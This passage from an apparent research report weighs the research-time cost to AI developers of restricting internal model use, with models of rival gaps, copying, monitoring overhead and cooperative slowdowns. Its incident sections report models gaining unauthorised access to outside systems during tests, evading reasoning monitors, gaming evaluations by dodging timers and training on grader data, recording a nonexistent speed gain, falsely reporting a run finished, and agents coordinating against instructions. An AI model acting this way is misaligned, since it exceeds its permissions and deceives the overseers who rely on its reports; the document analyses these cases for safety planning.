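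Unlike a loss of effort, a lower F makes the gap with the rival widen indefinitely, even when both developers are well below the threshold of 1. Suppose the rival has an F of 0.56 and its outside inputs grow just fast enough for its efficiency to triple each year. A restricted developer with the same inputs but an F of 0.50 would eventually improve only 2.6-fold a year. Its efficiency relative to its rival's would then fall by another 12 per cent, or about 0.9 ECI points, every year.

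A permanent ceiling on capability would be much worse. If a developer never let its researchers use anything stronger than today's model, later improvements would give them no further help, and its F would be zero from then on. With the same inputs, its efficiency would grow about 1.6-fold a year, and it would fall behind by another four ECI points each year. A developer that wants to limit its losses should therefore choose a delay with a definite end over a ceiling, and should choose approval rules that people can apply faster as agents speed up.

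Burtsev simulates a similar case with three laboratories that share few of their advances. All three put in the same effort, but the leader starts with feedback exactly at the threshold and the other two start below it. Their capabilities gradually diverge. He chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, so the simulation cannot be used to estimate how fast real companies would diverge.

### How other models of two rivals compare

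Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models competition between two economic blocs. In his model, the gap in technology changes at a rate equal to a constant, plus a multiple of the gap itself, plus an effect from differences in how widely each bloc uses AI. The first two terms match the two-developer equation. Let *g* be the growth rate of efficiency and *G* the gap, now in logarithms of efficiency. For a small τ, the gap changes at about

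d*G*/d*t* = *g*τ − *g*(1 − F)*G*

The restriction widens the gap at a constant rate. If F is below 1, the second term offsets more of this widening as the gap grows, until the two cancel and the gap stops growing. If F is above 1, the second term changes sign and widens the gap further.

Sytsma's simulations, which cover many assumptions, also produce two kinds of outcome, one in which early leads shrink and one in which modest leads compound. But he finds that leads can compound even if AI does not improve itself, because wide use of AI can generate data for better models and income for more hardware. A restriction on internal use could therefore also cost a developer data and income if it delayed products. His model describes whole economies in which AI can replace all human labour, so it supports the distinction between the two outcomes more than it supports any particular figure for companies.

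In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower, whose research speeds up as their AI improves, and asks how far the leader can slow down without the follower overtaking it. The answer does not depend on the strength of this feedback, just as the lag in the two-developer equation does not depend on F. When the two countries have equal capability, their models help them equally, so which one moves ahead depends only on the rest of their research capacity.

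In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full-speed pace when compared at the same capability and date. The leader could therefore cut the share of its computing power used for research from 50 per cent to slightly under 1 per cent and still stay ahead. A company whose rival has similar staff and chips has no such margin, and any restriction it keeps in place will eventually let the rival pass if neither learns from the other.

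In Gan's model, the follower learns from the leader, and it learns more when the gap is wider. The two-developer equation leaves this out, so it will overstate the gap between companies that can learn from each other's work.

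## Can a restricted developer make up the difference from its rivals' work?

A restricted developer can recover some of its lost research speed by using what its rivals produce. It can buy access to their released models, build on models that anyone may download, read their papers, hire their staff or train its own models on their models' answers. If these channels close a fixed share of the gap each month, the gap levels off even if the restriction is permanent. Its eventual size depends on how fast the developer can copy, and the available figures for that speed are mostly assumptions.

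### The fast-follower argument

Suppose a leading developer uses one model to help build a second, uses the second to help build a third, and then sells access to the third. A rival can buy that access and use the third model to build a fourth. The rival then has the best model without paying for the research behind the second and third. If this is right, a lead in AI-assisted research is worth much less than it seems, because selling the resulting model speeds up everyone else's research too.

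For a restricted developer, the argument is partly right. A loss of research effort compounds because weaker models give researchers less help. That part of the loss disappears if the researchers can use a rival's best model instead. In the two-developer equation, the restricted developer's efficiency would then rise at the rate

(1 − τ) · *R* · *A*^F

where *A* is now the rival's efficiency. This is always 1 − τ times the rival's own rate. If monitoring took 10 per cent of the developer's research effort, its efficiency would eventually settle 10 per cent below the rival's, whatever F is. With only its own models to work with, it would settle 21 per cent below at F = 0.56.

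However, access to a model does not include the methods used to build it. The follower still has to discover the improvements that went into the second and third models, or learn them some other way. A better assistant speeds up that search, but the follower still needs chips and time for experiments.

If a restricted developer keeps its strongest model off its computing clusters because an agent might damage them, it has the same reason to keep out a rival's equally strong model. Other followers don't have this problem. A released model has usually had more testing, but the developer could not inspect the model's internal activity, which OpenAI's monitors do with its own models, and it would have to send its code and research plans to a competitor's servers.

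### What leaders keep for themselves

The main objection to the fast-follower argument is that leaders don't have to sell their best models. They could sell weaker general models, strong models for narrow tasks, or products that AI helped them build. They could also limit how much outsiders use a model, which would make sense if their own AI researchers needed most of the chips.

Evidence on how long developers wait before releasing a model comes from individual cases, such as the six weeks for Mythos Preview and the six months for GPT-4. The commentary in AI Frontiers describes months of internal use as normal for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also mentions an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but was still months from release in August 2025. Companies rarely announce when internal use begins, so outsiders cannot calculate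 an average.

The best models gain 1.25 ECI points a month, so a follower that had to wait even six weeks for each new model would be using one about 1.7 points weaker than the leader's. That would reduce its research effort by 7 to 14 per cent, depending on whether AI as a whole doubles or quadruples research output. A developer that holds back its own models for a month loses 5 to 10 per cent of its research effort.

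A restricted developer would gain little from buying an equally advanced rival's model during a one-month delay, because it could use its own new model before the rival's went on sale. Buying helps more if the restriction lasts longer than the rival's period of internal use, or if the restricted developer is already behind. A buyer would always be a little behind the seller unless developers had to share their internal models, as some people propose.

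### Contracts and cut-offs

A leader can also sell its model to everyone except its competitors. AI companies' terms commonly forbid customers from using a model to build a competing one. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in August 2025. A restricted developer that relied on a rival's model for its research could lose access in the same way.

OpenAI's dispute with the coding tool Cursor shows how difficult a cut-off can be. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the final date and would provide no future models in the meantime. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had already broken them.

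The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI temporarily extended Cursor's access on 12 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and included its most capable model, Astra. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement has stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs.

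OpenAI did not explain its change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays a guess by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI did not want to turn away a popular coding tool while trying to raise revenue before a stock market listing.

The planned cut-off would also have had gaps. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* notes that Cursor's users could still have reached OpenAI's models with their own accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Cursor's chief executive said that those models handled only about 5 per cent of its users' traffic. One seller's refusal also has little effect if other developers sell similar models, and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised Cursor more computing power for Claude.

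OpenAI could still delay Cursor's access to its newest model. If OpenAI kept to its August notice, Cursor had to wait about three months after Astra's launch to offer it. A rival laboratory would probably be easier to refuse than Cursor, because refusing it would not upset many outside programmers.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models on their own chips. The developers cannot withdraw these open-weight models, and a company that uses one does not have to send its code to anyone.

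Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. At the current pace of progress, that gap equals five ECI points. A developer that used only open models in its research would therefore have 19 to 35 per cent less research effort than one using the best closed model. The true difference is probably larger, because Epoch AI can score only the models it can use, and the leading developers have newer ones internally.

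Open models therefore do little to offset a short restriction for a leading developer. During a one-month delay, its previous model is probably still better than anything it could download. Open models matter more because they limit how far behind a developer can fall. Even a developer that stopped using its own models completely could work with four-month-old technology.

A company can also use an open model as the starting point for its own, which lets it skip the first and most general stage of training. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. But Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models. In their report, the committees propose banning Chinese models from work on federal contracts.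 They also think the United States has no open model that competes on both price and performance. American developers could therefore lose much of their ability to build on open models for political reasons.

### Methods and the people who know them

A restricted developer can use published methods in its own training, which can help it catch up in a way that access to a rival's finished model cannot. It still takes time after publication to build a model with those methods. Google researchers published the transformer design in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used that design, a year later.

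Developers now keep many of their best methods secret, but rivals can still learn from a release what is possible. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1. Sytsma notes that R1 appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, despite US controls on chip exports. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so it is unclear how much of that progress came from independent research.

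Staff who change employers can bring knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. A new researcher can start sharing this within weeks, but can't share the old employer's code or model weights. Buying a company brings in a whole team at once. In June 2026, SpaceX announced that it had agreed to buy Cursor, which had already helped to train SpaceX's Grok models, and it completed the purchase in August. The deal valued Cursor at $60 billion, so few developers could afford to catch up this way.

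Knowledge can also spread through theft and leaks. AI Frontiers describes a 2023 break-in at OpenAI in which a hacker obtained details of how its researchers design models, and a July 2025 incident in which a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A thief does not have to wait for a model's release, but theft is more likely to help an unscrupulous rival than a developer that restricts its models for safety reasons.

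### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can begin as soon as the stronger model goes on sale, and does not need to know how the rival built it. According to Engadget, Musk admitted during a court case that xAI had used OpenAI's models this way. OpenAI's terms forbid the practice, and OpenAI says xAI's terms are similar.

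Sellers can make distillation less useful by hiding part of what a model produces. OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of its reasoning models, partly because a competitor could learn from the individual steps. It can also close suspicious accounts, but a determined competitor can open new ones.

Distillation mostly teaches a model what a stronger model can already do, so it can narrow a gap quickly but is a poor way to take the lead. The model may also learn the stronger one's faults, which would particularly worry a developer that restricts its models for safety reasons. There is no public estimate of how much xAI gained from distillation.

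### How copying limits the gap

The effect of all these channels together is easiest to see if the developer that is behind closes a fixed share of the gap each month. Let *v* be the rival's monthly gain in capability, *a* the restricted developer's gain from its own research, and δ the share of the gap that copying closes. The gap *G* then changes at the rate

d*G*/d*t* = *v* − *a* − δ*G*

When the gap is small, there is little to copy. As it widens, copying brings the restricted developer more each month, until this makes up for its slower research. The gap then stays at

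*G* = (*v* − *a*)/δ

Gan derives the same formula for two countries. Suppose the rival gains 1.25 ECI points a month and the restricted developer gains 10 per cent less, or 1.125 points. The table shows the gap for three rates of copying. The highest rate, 10.6 per cent a month, comes from Gan's calibration. The middle rate, 2.5 per cent, is the fastest catch-up rate that Sytsma considers in his model of two economic blocs.

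| Share of the gap closed each month | Gap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 points | 3.0 | 7.5 | Keeps growing |
| 2.5% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 10.6% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A gap of 1.2 points is about four weeks of progress, and a gap of five points is four months. If the developer then lifted its restriction and returned to full speed, copying would halve the gap in under seven months at the faster rate, or in more than two years at the slower one.

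Copying can also contain a gap that feedback would otherwise widen. In the earlier equation, with *g* as the growth rate of efficiency and *G* in logarithms of efficiency, copying adds a third term:

d*G*/d*t* = *g*τ + *g*(F − 1)*G* − δ*G*

Even if F is above 1, the gap levels off as long as δ is larger than *g*(F − 1). With F at 1.2 and efficiency tripling each year, both rates of copying are fast enough for this to happen. But *g* rises when progress accelerates. At the faster rate of copying, the gap would no longer level off once efficiency was growing nearly six times as fast as today. At the slower rate, that would happen once efficiency was growing about 1.4 times as fast as today.

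The assumption of a fixed share may also be wrong. If a developer can copy a rival's advances only once they are public, it has to wait a fixed time, however large the gap is. Suppose the rival keeps its advances private for two months and copying them takes another two. The restricted developer would then be at most four months behind, even if its own research stopped, but copying alone could not bring it any closer. A four-month lag equals five points at today's pace and would equal 50 if progress became ten times as fast.

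### When a lead feeds itself

Sytsma thinks catching up is harder than these calculations suggest. In about half of his 4,000 simulations, the leading bloc's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 96 per cent of those cases, the technology gap reinforced itself, because better AI sped up the leader's research more than copying helped the follower.

This result depends heavily on the range of values he chose. He let the technology gap change by itself at anything from −30 to +50 per cent a year, with every rate equally likely, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed that the gap would widen. Roughly 78 per cent of those ended in a 100-fold income gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. The simulations show what would happen if copying were too slow to offset the feedback, but not how likely that is.

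The upper limit of 50 per cent already allows for copying. Sytsma assumes that AI makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress affects the general quality of its technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after the follower copies the leader. He did not measure that quarter. He also keeps the rate of catch-up constant, and notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, the runaway cases would end in a very large but finite gap.

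A developer that copies a rival's methods still needs the chips to use them. Of the 82 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap without self-feeding technology, 80 did so because the leader spent its higher income on hardware. A restricted developer that lost enough income could therefore keep up with its rival's ideas and still fall behind in computing power.

Sytsma's rates of catch-up also suit national economies better than AI companies. He bases the fastest rate, 30 per cent a year, on studies of how quickly past research loses value, which usually assume about 15 per cent a year. AI companies probably learn from one another much faster than that, since they hire from the same pool of researchers and can test each other's products on the day of release.

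### Gan's model of a pause between countries

Gan assumes much faster copying. His follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's work. He did not measure this share but chose values that would make the follower take 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped completely. He took that 12-month target from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

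The follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead because copying slows as the gap closes. If its own research proceeds at a constant speed *a* and the gap is *G* when the leader stops, it catches up after

ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months

When a trailing developer has nearly caught up, it has almost nothing left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. A developer that pauses while ahead of a weaker rival therefore has more time than its lead suggests.

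This extra time disappears when the rivals are similar. In Gan's model, a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research catches up in 4.4 months. It needs less than six months because its chips are more powerful than those the leader had when it did the same work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind resemble this case more than they resemble Gan's weak follower, so the 12-month figure is a poor guide to how long one of them could safely pause.

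Gan also tests a rule that makes the leader's researchers use an older model, similar to delays some companies have imposed. The leader stays ahead, but at one point the follower could catch up within 3.9 months if the leader stopped, compared with 9.9 months at the closest point of a full-speed race. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when its newest models would have helped research most. It reduces the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe, but raises the overall chance from 80 to 87 per cent because the follower gets close to the leader having done less safety research. These probabilities describe the scenario and are not forecasts.

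In these simulations, only the initial follower learns from its rival, even if it takes the lead. Real companies would probably copy each other, so a restricted developer that lost its lead would start to benefit from its rival's work, and the new gap would level off as in the table above.

Gan mainly studies an agreement in which both countries pause. Neither then falls behind, but either could restart in secret. Because chips keep improving during the pause, a secret programme would need less time to catch up if it began later. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it restarts on the first day, 8.6 months if it restarts after a year and 5.7 months if it restarts after two years.

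Whether the agreement lasts depends on inspections. In Gan's example, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a successful secret restart at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A country that restarts and gets caught ends up in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 per cent

Inspections cost more when inspectors have less time, because they have to search harder. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding the race. At the costs Gan assumes, spending that much gives a 32 per cent chance of detection only if the inspectors have at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this after 18.9 months, and the agreement is then no longer worth its cost. Halving the cost of inspections would keep the agreement worthwhile for almost 32 months.

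Gan chose these values to illustrate the mechanism. He counts the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes its paused model, which makes secret restarts look especially damaging. Yet in the same simulation, a leader that waits out the full three-year pause still reaches the final level of AI first, because its research is so much faster. Rivals with equal computing power would not have this advantage. If one of them were six months behind, the agreement could not begin at the assumed cost of inspections, though it could at half that cost.

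## Does restraint also save research time?

The calculations so far count every restriction as lost research. But a restriction can save time if it prevents an incident that would have stopped work for longer, or keeps researchers from building on results that turn out to be wrong. Safety researchers use the strongest models too, though, so a restriction can also slow the work that would allow the developer to lift it.

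### What the summer's incidents cost

Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview kept the model from most staff for one day. In July 2026, it came to light that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies halted training for weeks as a result, and OpenAI also halted much of the internal use of its models.

Investigating the incidents took further work. In its later assessment, Anthropic describes searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity. It then found another incident, from January, in records this search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million records. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, and to give METR access to its staff.

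A one-day review is an unusually quick precaution, though. From April, Anthropic ran a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. During this effort, it moved the 150 product engineers, as Fortune (2026) also reports, and product teams stopped work on most new features. The effort took months, but Anthropic admits that it still overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The incidents happened in those evaluations.

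Anthropic's training problems suggest that precautions take less time when they come early. In February, the company lost only three days of training when it undid Mythos Preview's reward gaming. It lost up to a month to the freeze in April. Before the freeze, staff were producing training environments faster than the company could check them, and people could not keep up with those its monitors flagged. If Anthropic had limited new environments to the number it could check, it might have avoided the freeze.

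### Would more caution have prevented them?

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Checking an environment's settings before each test takes very little research time.

A longer review of the models might not have helped. Anthropic's pre-release testing gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, partly because no exercise had both lacked a permitted solution and given mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

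Monitoring would have done better. Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents, and the new ones that immediately block actions caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic built those monitors after the incidents, so this is weaker evidence that they work. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case, in which the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

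Restricting internal use would not have prevented any of these incidents, because all of them happened during evaluations. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. A developer that withheld a model from its own researchers but tested it the same way would have lost research time to both the restriction and the incident.

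### Work that nobody checks

Supervision can also save time by catching bad research. In tests of AI research skills, Anthropic found Mythos Preview cheating in two new ways. In one test, it moved its calculations outside the part of the program the timer measured. In another, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it.

Similar problems appeared in everyday work. An employee asked the model to make a program faster. After finishing, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement. Its notes gave a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded 7.473 as a new best. Anyone who trusted the record would have believed in a 1.4 per cent gain that did not exist. In another session, the model misread a training run's target as its progress so far and reported that the run had finished.

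Errors in training can also affect the next model. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or could have exploited. In simulations, the new model attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards to get high scores. Before this training, the same model behaved much better, as did several released models. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to its real incidents, so skipping checks to save time may lead to a much longer halt later.

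Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could do worse and deliberately "poison" the development of its successors. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its own incidents had goals beyond the assigned task.

### How much people can review

Checking takes time as well, and AI can produce code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output of code changes within a year. It used records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

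By April 2026, AI had raised a developer's output by about half on the strictest comparison. The company's total proposed changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of proposed changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
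| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the company had still required people to review 89 per cent of changes, and its reviewers had got through as many as they actually did, it could have handled about 2.4 times the original number of changes, 24 per cent fewer than its actual total. This gives a rough idea of how much a rule requiring human approval could reduce code output, though the loss in research would be smaller.

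He and colleagues found little sign that the missing reviews did harm. Neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the share that needed quick fixes rose. These measures miss slower problems, such as code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an ordinary software business, and its developers chose when to start using AI. Even so, the study is some evidence against the idea that less human review soon wastes more time than it saves.

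Research may need more human review than ordinary software because a false result can look like a success, while faulty code often crashes or fails a test. The company also found careful review the hardest thing to increase. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If research depends on careful review, limiting agents to the amount of work people can check loses little, because nobody would have read the extra work properly.

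Some AI research code also gets less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. For people classed as "fleet operators", presumably those running many agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference.

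### Safety research needs strong models too

Restricting the strongest model could also prolong the restriction by slowing research into making the model safe. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much models can contribute to that research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten common failures to fix, including deception, flattery and the leaking of private information.

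Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. An automatic evaluator then scored the result. The agents could see one another's results and kept trying new methods until their scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a hidden test checked whether their improvements were genuine.

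The best methods improved results on the hidden test for all ten failures and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the study shows that withholding a strong model could slow this kind of safety research considerably.

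A second experiment suggests that the strongest model may not be necessary for alignment research. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5, which scores two points lower than Opus 4.8 on the ECI, to train an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent. The released version, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 per cent.

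Two ECI points correspond to about seven weeks of progress, so a developer could have withheld a new model for that long and still done much of this work with the older one. However, the audit score that Chen and colleagues reported is the same one Sonnet 5 had been working to improve, and the audit covers only ten failures. They also did not give Opus 4.8 the same task, so nobody knows how much faster that model would have been.

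Work on the hardest safety problems has no automatic measure of success. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because models can hide misbehaviour and safety is difficult to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its next model is safe. If so, access to the strongest model would produce more safety research but might not let the developer lift a restriction sooner.

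Testing the barriers around a new model may require the model itself, because an older and weaker one may miss weaknesses that the new one can find. Anthropic has its newest models search for flaws in their own closed environments, and OpenAI did the same before restarting training in October. A developer that stopped all use of a model could not do this testing, so even a strict pause needs an exception for it.

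Safety research also needs checking. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a higher score. If each undetected case wasted five working days of later research, the average waste would be 0.12 days, or about an hour, per attempt. Having a person check every attempt would then save time only if each check took less than an hour. At that rate, it makes more sense to automate the checks and have people look only at suspicious cases.

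### Restricting some uses and not others

A developer can make restraint less harmful to its research by limiting the uses that carry the most risk for the least research benefit. Internet access looks like a good candidate. When Chen and colleagues removed it from their agents, they detected no loss in performance, though the agents still had a survey of earlier research. Removing that survey reduced the agents' score from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Preventing the agents from seeing one another's results reduced it from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

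These results suggest that keeping agents apart may slow research more than keeping them offline. But there is also a safety reason to limit contact, because Chan and colleagues describe how agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated despite instructions to work separately. Letting agents share results on a board that the developer monitors may keep most of the benefit of contact.

Developers can also sort tasks by risk in advance. Anthropic paused only its higher-risk training environments, whereas OpenAI stopped a broad class of work and sorted it afterwards. If OpenAI had already known which work was safe to continue, it would probably have lost less time.

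Monitoring lets developers keep using a model, but it takes computing power. OpenAI estimated an overhead of 20 per cent for its system, though this varies substantially between kinds of work. Developers can limit the overhead by closely examining only suspicious activity. In Anthropic's search for past incidents, a simple first scan selected 9.2 million of the 481 million records, about 2 per cent, for Claude to examine more closely.

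Monitors that stop work immediately can interrupt harmless tasks. Anthropic's new monitor ends a task as soon as it flags an attempt to escape, whereas OpenAI first gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI's approach protects more research from false alarms but gives a real problem longer to develop.

### When restraint pays for itself

A restriction saves research time overall if it prevents more lost work than it causes. The next table shows how many halts each of three precautions would need to prevent to do this. It assumes a fourfold research uplift. At that uplift, a two-week halt of internal use sets research back by about five days, as calculated earlier. Stopping all research for two weeks sets it back by 14 days.

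| Precaution | Research lost each year | Halts of internal use it must prevent | Complete stops it must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour review of every model | 1.3 days | 1 every 4 years | 1 every 11 years |
| Monitoring that costs 2% of research effort | 7 days | 3 every 2 years | 1 every 2 years |
| One-month delay to every model | 37 days | 7 or 8 a year | Nearly 3 a year |

If the uplift is twofold and a halt stops only internal use, reviews and delays still have to prevent about the same number of halts to break even, because the halts and these precautions both take about half as much research time. Monitoring would have to prevent between two and three such halts a year.

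A day's review could easily save more research time than it takes, and monitoring plausibly could too, given that OpenAI had two major halts between July and September. But OpenAI had already expanded its monitoring before the September incident, so monitoring does not prevent every halt. Delaying every model by a month is very unlikely to save as much research time as it takes, so a developer would need another reason to do it, such as reducing the risk of serious harm to other people.

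The comparison also assumes that an incident leads to a halt. Most of the research time lost in the summer was lost because the companies chose to stop work and fix their systems. Anthropic's January incident did not stop any research for months because nobody had noticed it. Better monitoring can therefore lead to more halts at first, and a rival that does not look for incidents may avoid halting until one causes damage it cannot ignore.

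## Does the fear of falling behind change what developers choose?

A developer has to decide on a restriction before it knows how far behind the restriction will put it, so it acts on what it expects. As calculated earlier, a developer that delays internal use of every new model eventually falls behind by the length of the delay multiplied by F/(1 − F). Suppose it would accept a lag of up to two months in return for an extra month of safety work on each model. It would accept the delay if it believed F was 0.56, which implies a lag of about 39 days, but reject it if it believed F was 0.8, which implies a lag of four months. The decision changes at F = 2/3, and the available evidence isn't enough to determine whether F is above or below that value.

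A developer that overestimates F is unlikely to discover its mistake, because it never restricts its models and so never sees how far behind a restriction would put it. Even a developer that tries a restriction learns little in the first year, when a gap that will level off looks much like one that will keep growing.

A developer's choice also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. If equal developers all adopt the same restriction, none of them falls behind, whatever the value of F. But two developers that would both gain from restricting their models together may still refuse, because each expects the other to continue without restrictions.

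### Two firms that share a risk of disaster

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In its model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which could mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

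A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, but it can then happen at any time. A wider gap never lowers the risk. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

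In the model, no firm can go faster than 1, however capable its technology becomes. Better AI therefore does not speed up research, and a capability gap cannot compound. The firms may still race, because a lead raises profits while it lasts.

What they do depends on the effective hazard, a single constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the model's changing risk. There are two cutoffs:

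(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α

Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain a slowdown. Between the cutoffs, racing and slowing down are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. Above the upper cutoff, the firms can still sustain a slowdown, but permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit that both firms get from racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms do better by racing, even after allowing for disaster. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races regardless. The risk depends only on the more capable firm, so the leader can reduce it by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up. The leader also gives up growth worth (1 − *g*)α, so it slows down alone only if the hazard is larger than that.

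In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both equilibria exist. One firm has a small lead and is level with safety. The table shows the value of that firm's future profits relative to its current rate of profit. The lower two values come from Fudenberg and Koh, and the top one follows from the same assumptions.

| What the leader does | What its rival does | Value to the leader |
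|---|---|---|
| Keeps pace with safety | Catches up, then keeps pace with safety too | 0.370 |
| Races | Races | 0.345 |
| Keeps pace with safety until its rival catches up, then races | Races throughout | 0.340 |

Slowing down is the leader's best choice if its rival will eventually do the same, with a gain of about 7 per cent, and its worst choice if not, with a loss of 1.5 per cent. On these numbers, slowing down is worth trying if the leader thinks its rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to follow. Other values would give a different threshold.

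A slowdown also has to start early enough. Technology that is already ahead of safety remains dangerous during a pause, and if safety is so far behind that the wait would be long, the leader prefers to race forever. Faster safety research makes cooperation easier, because a firm that slows its technology to match gives up less growth. Cooperation is also easier when the danger is greater or when firms are more patient about future profits.

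### Hidden progress

In the basic model, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay between developing a technology and deploying it, during which a firm cannot see what its rival has developed. To sustain a slowdown, each firm keeps pace with safety as long as its rival appears to do so, and races forever once it sees that its rival has not.

If the delay is *L*, a firm that cheats can race for that long before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can then race too, but it never catches up because neither firm can exceed the maximum speed. A longer delay therefore makes cheating more attractive. If the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, a slowdown can last only if *L* is below a certain limit. If the effective hazard is above that cutoff, the firms can keep to a slowdown however long the delay is. If it is below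 the lower cutoff, no delay is short enough for a slowdown to last.

The longest delay a slowdown could survive can vary a lot. In the same example with a constant hazard, if racing together would double both firms' profits each year, a slowdown could survive a delay of about ten months with a hazard of 0.9, but only six or seven weeks with a hazard of 0.6. Delays of this length are realistic, since developers have used models internally for between six weeks and six months before release. The example's other numbers are less realistic, because its firms value a profit a year away at only an eighth of the same profit today.

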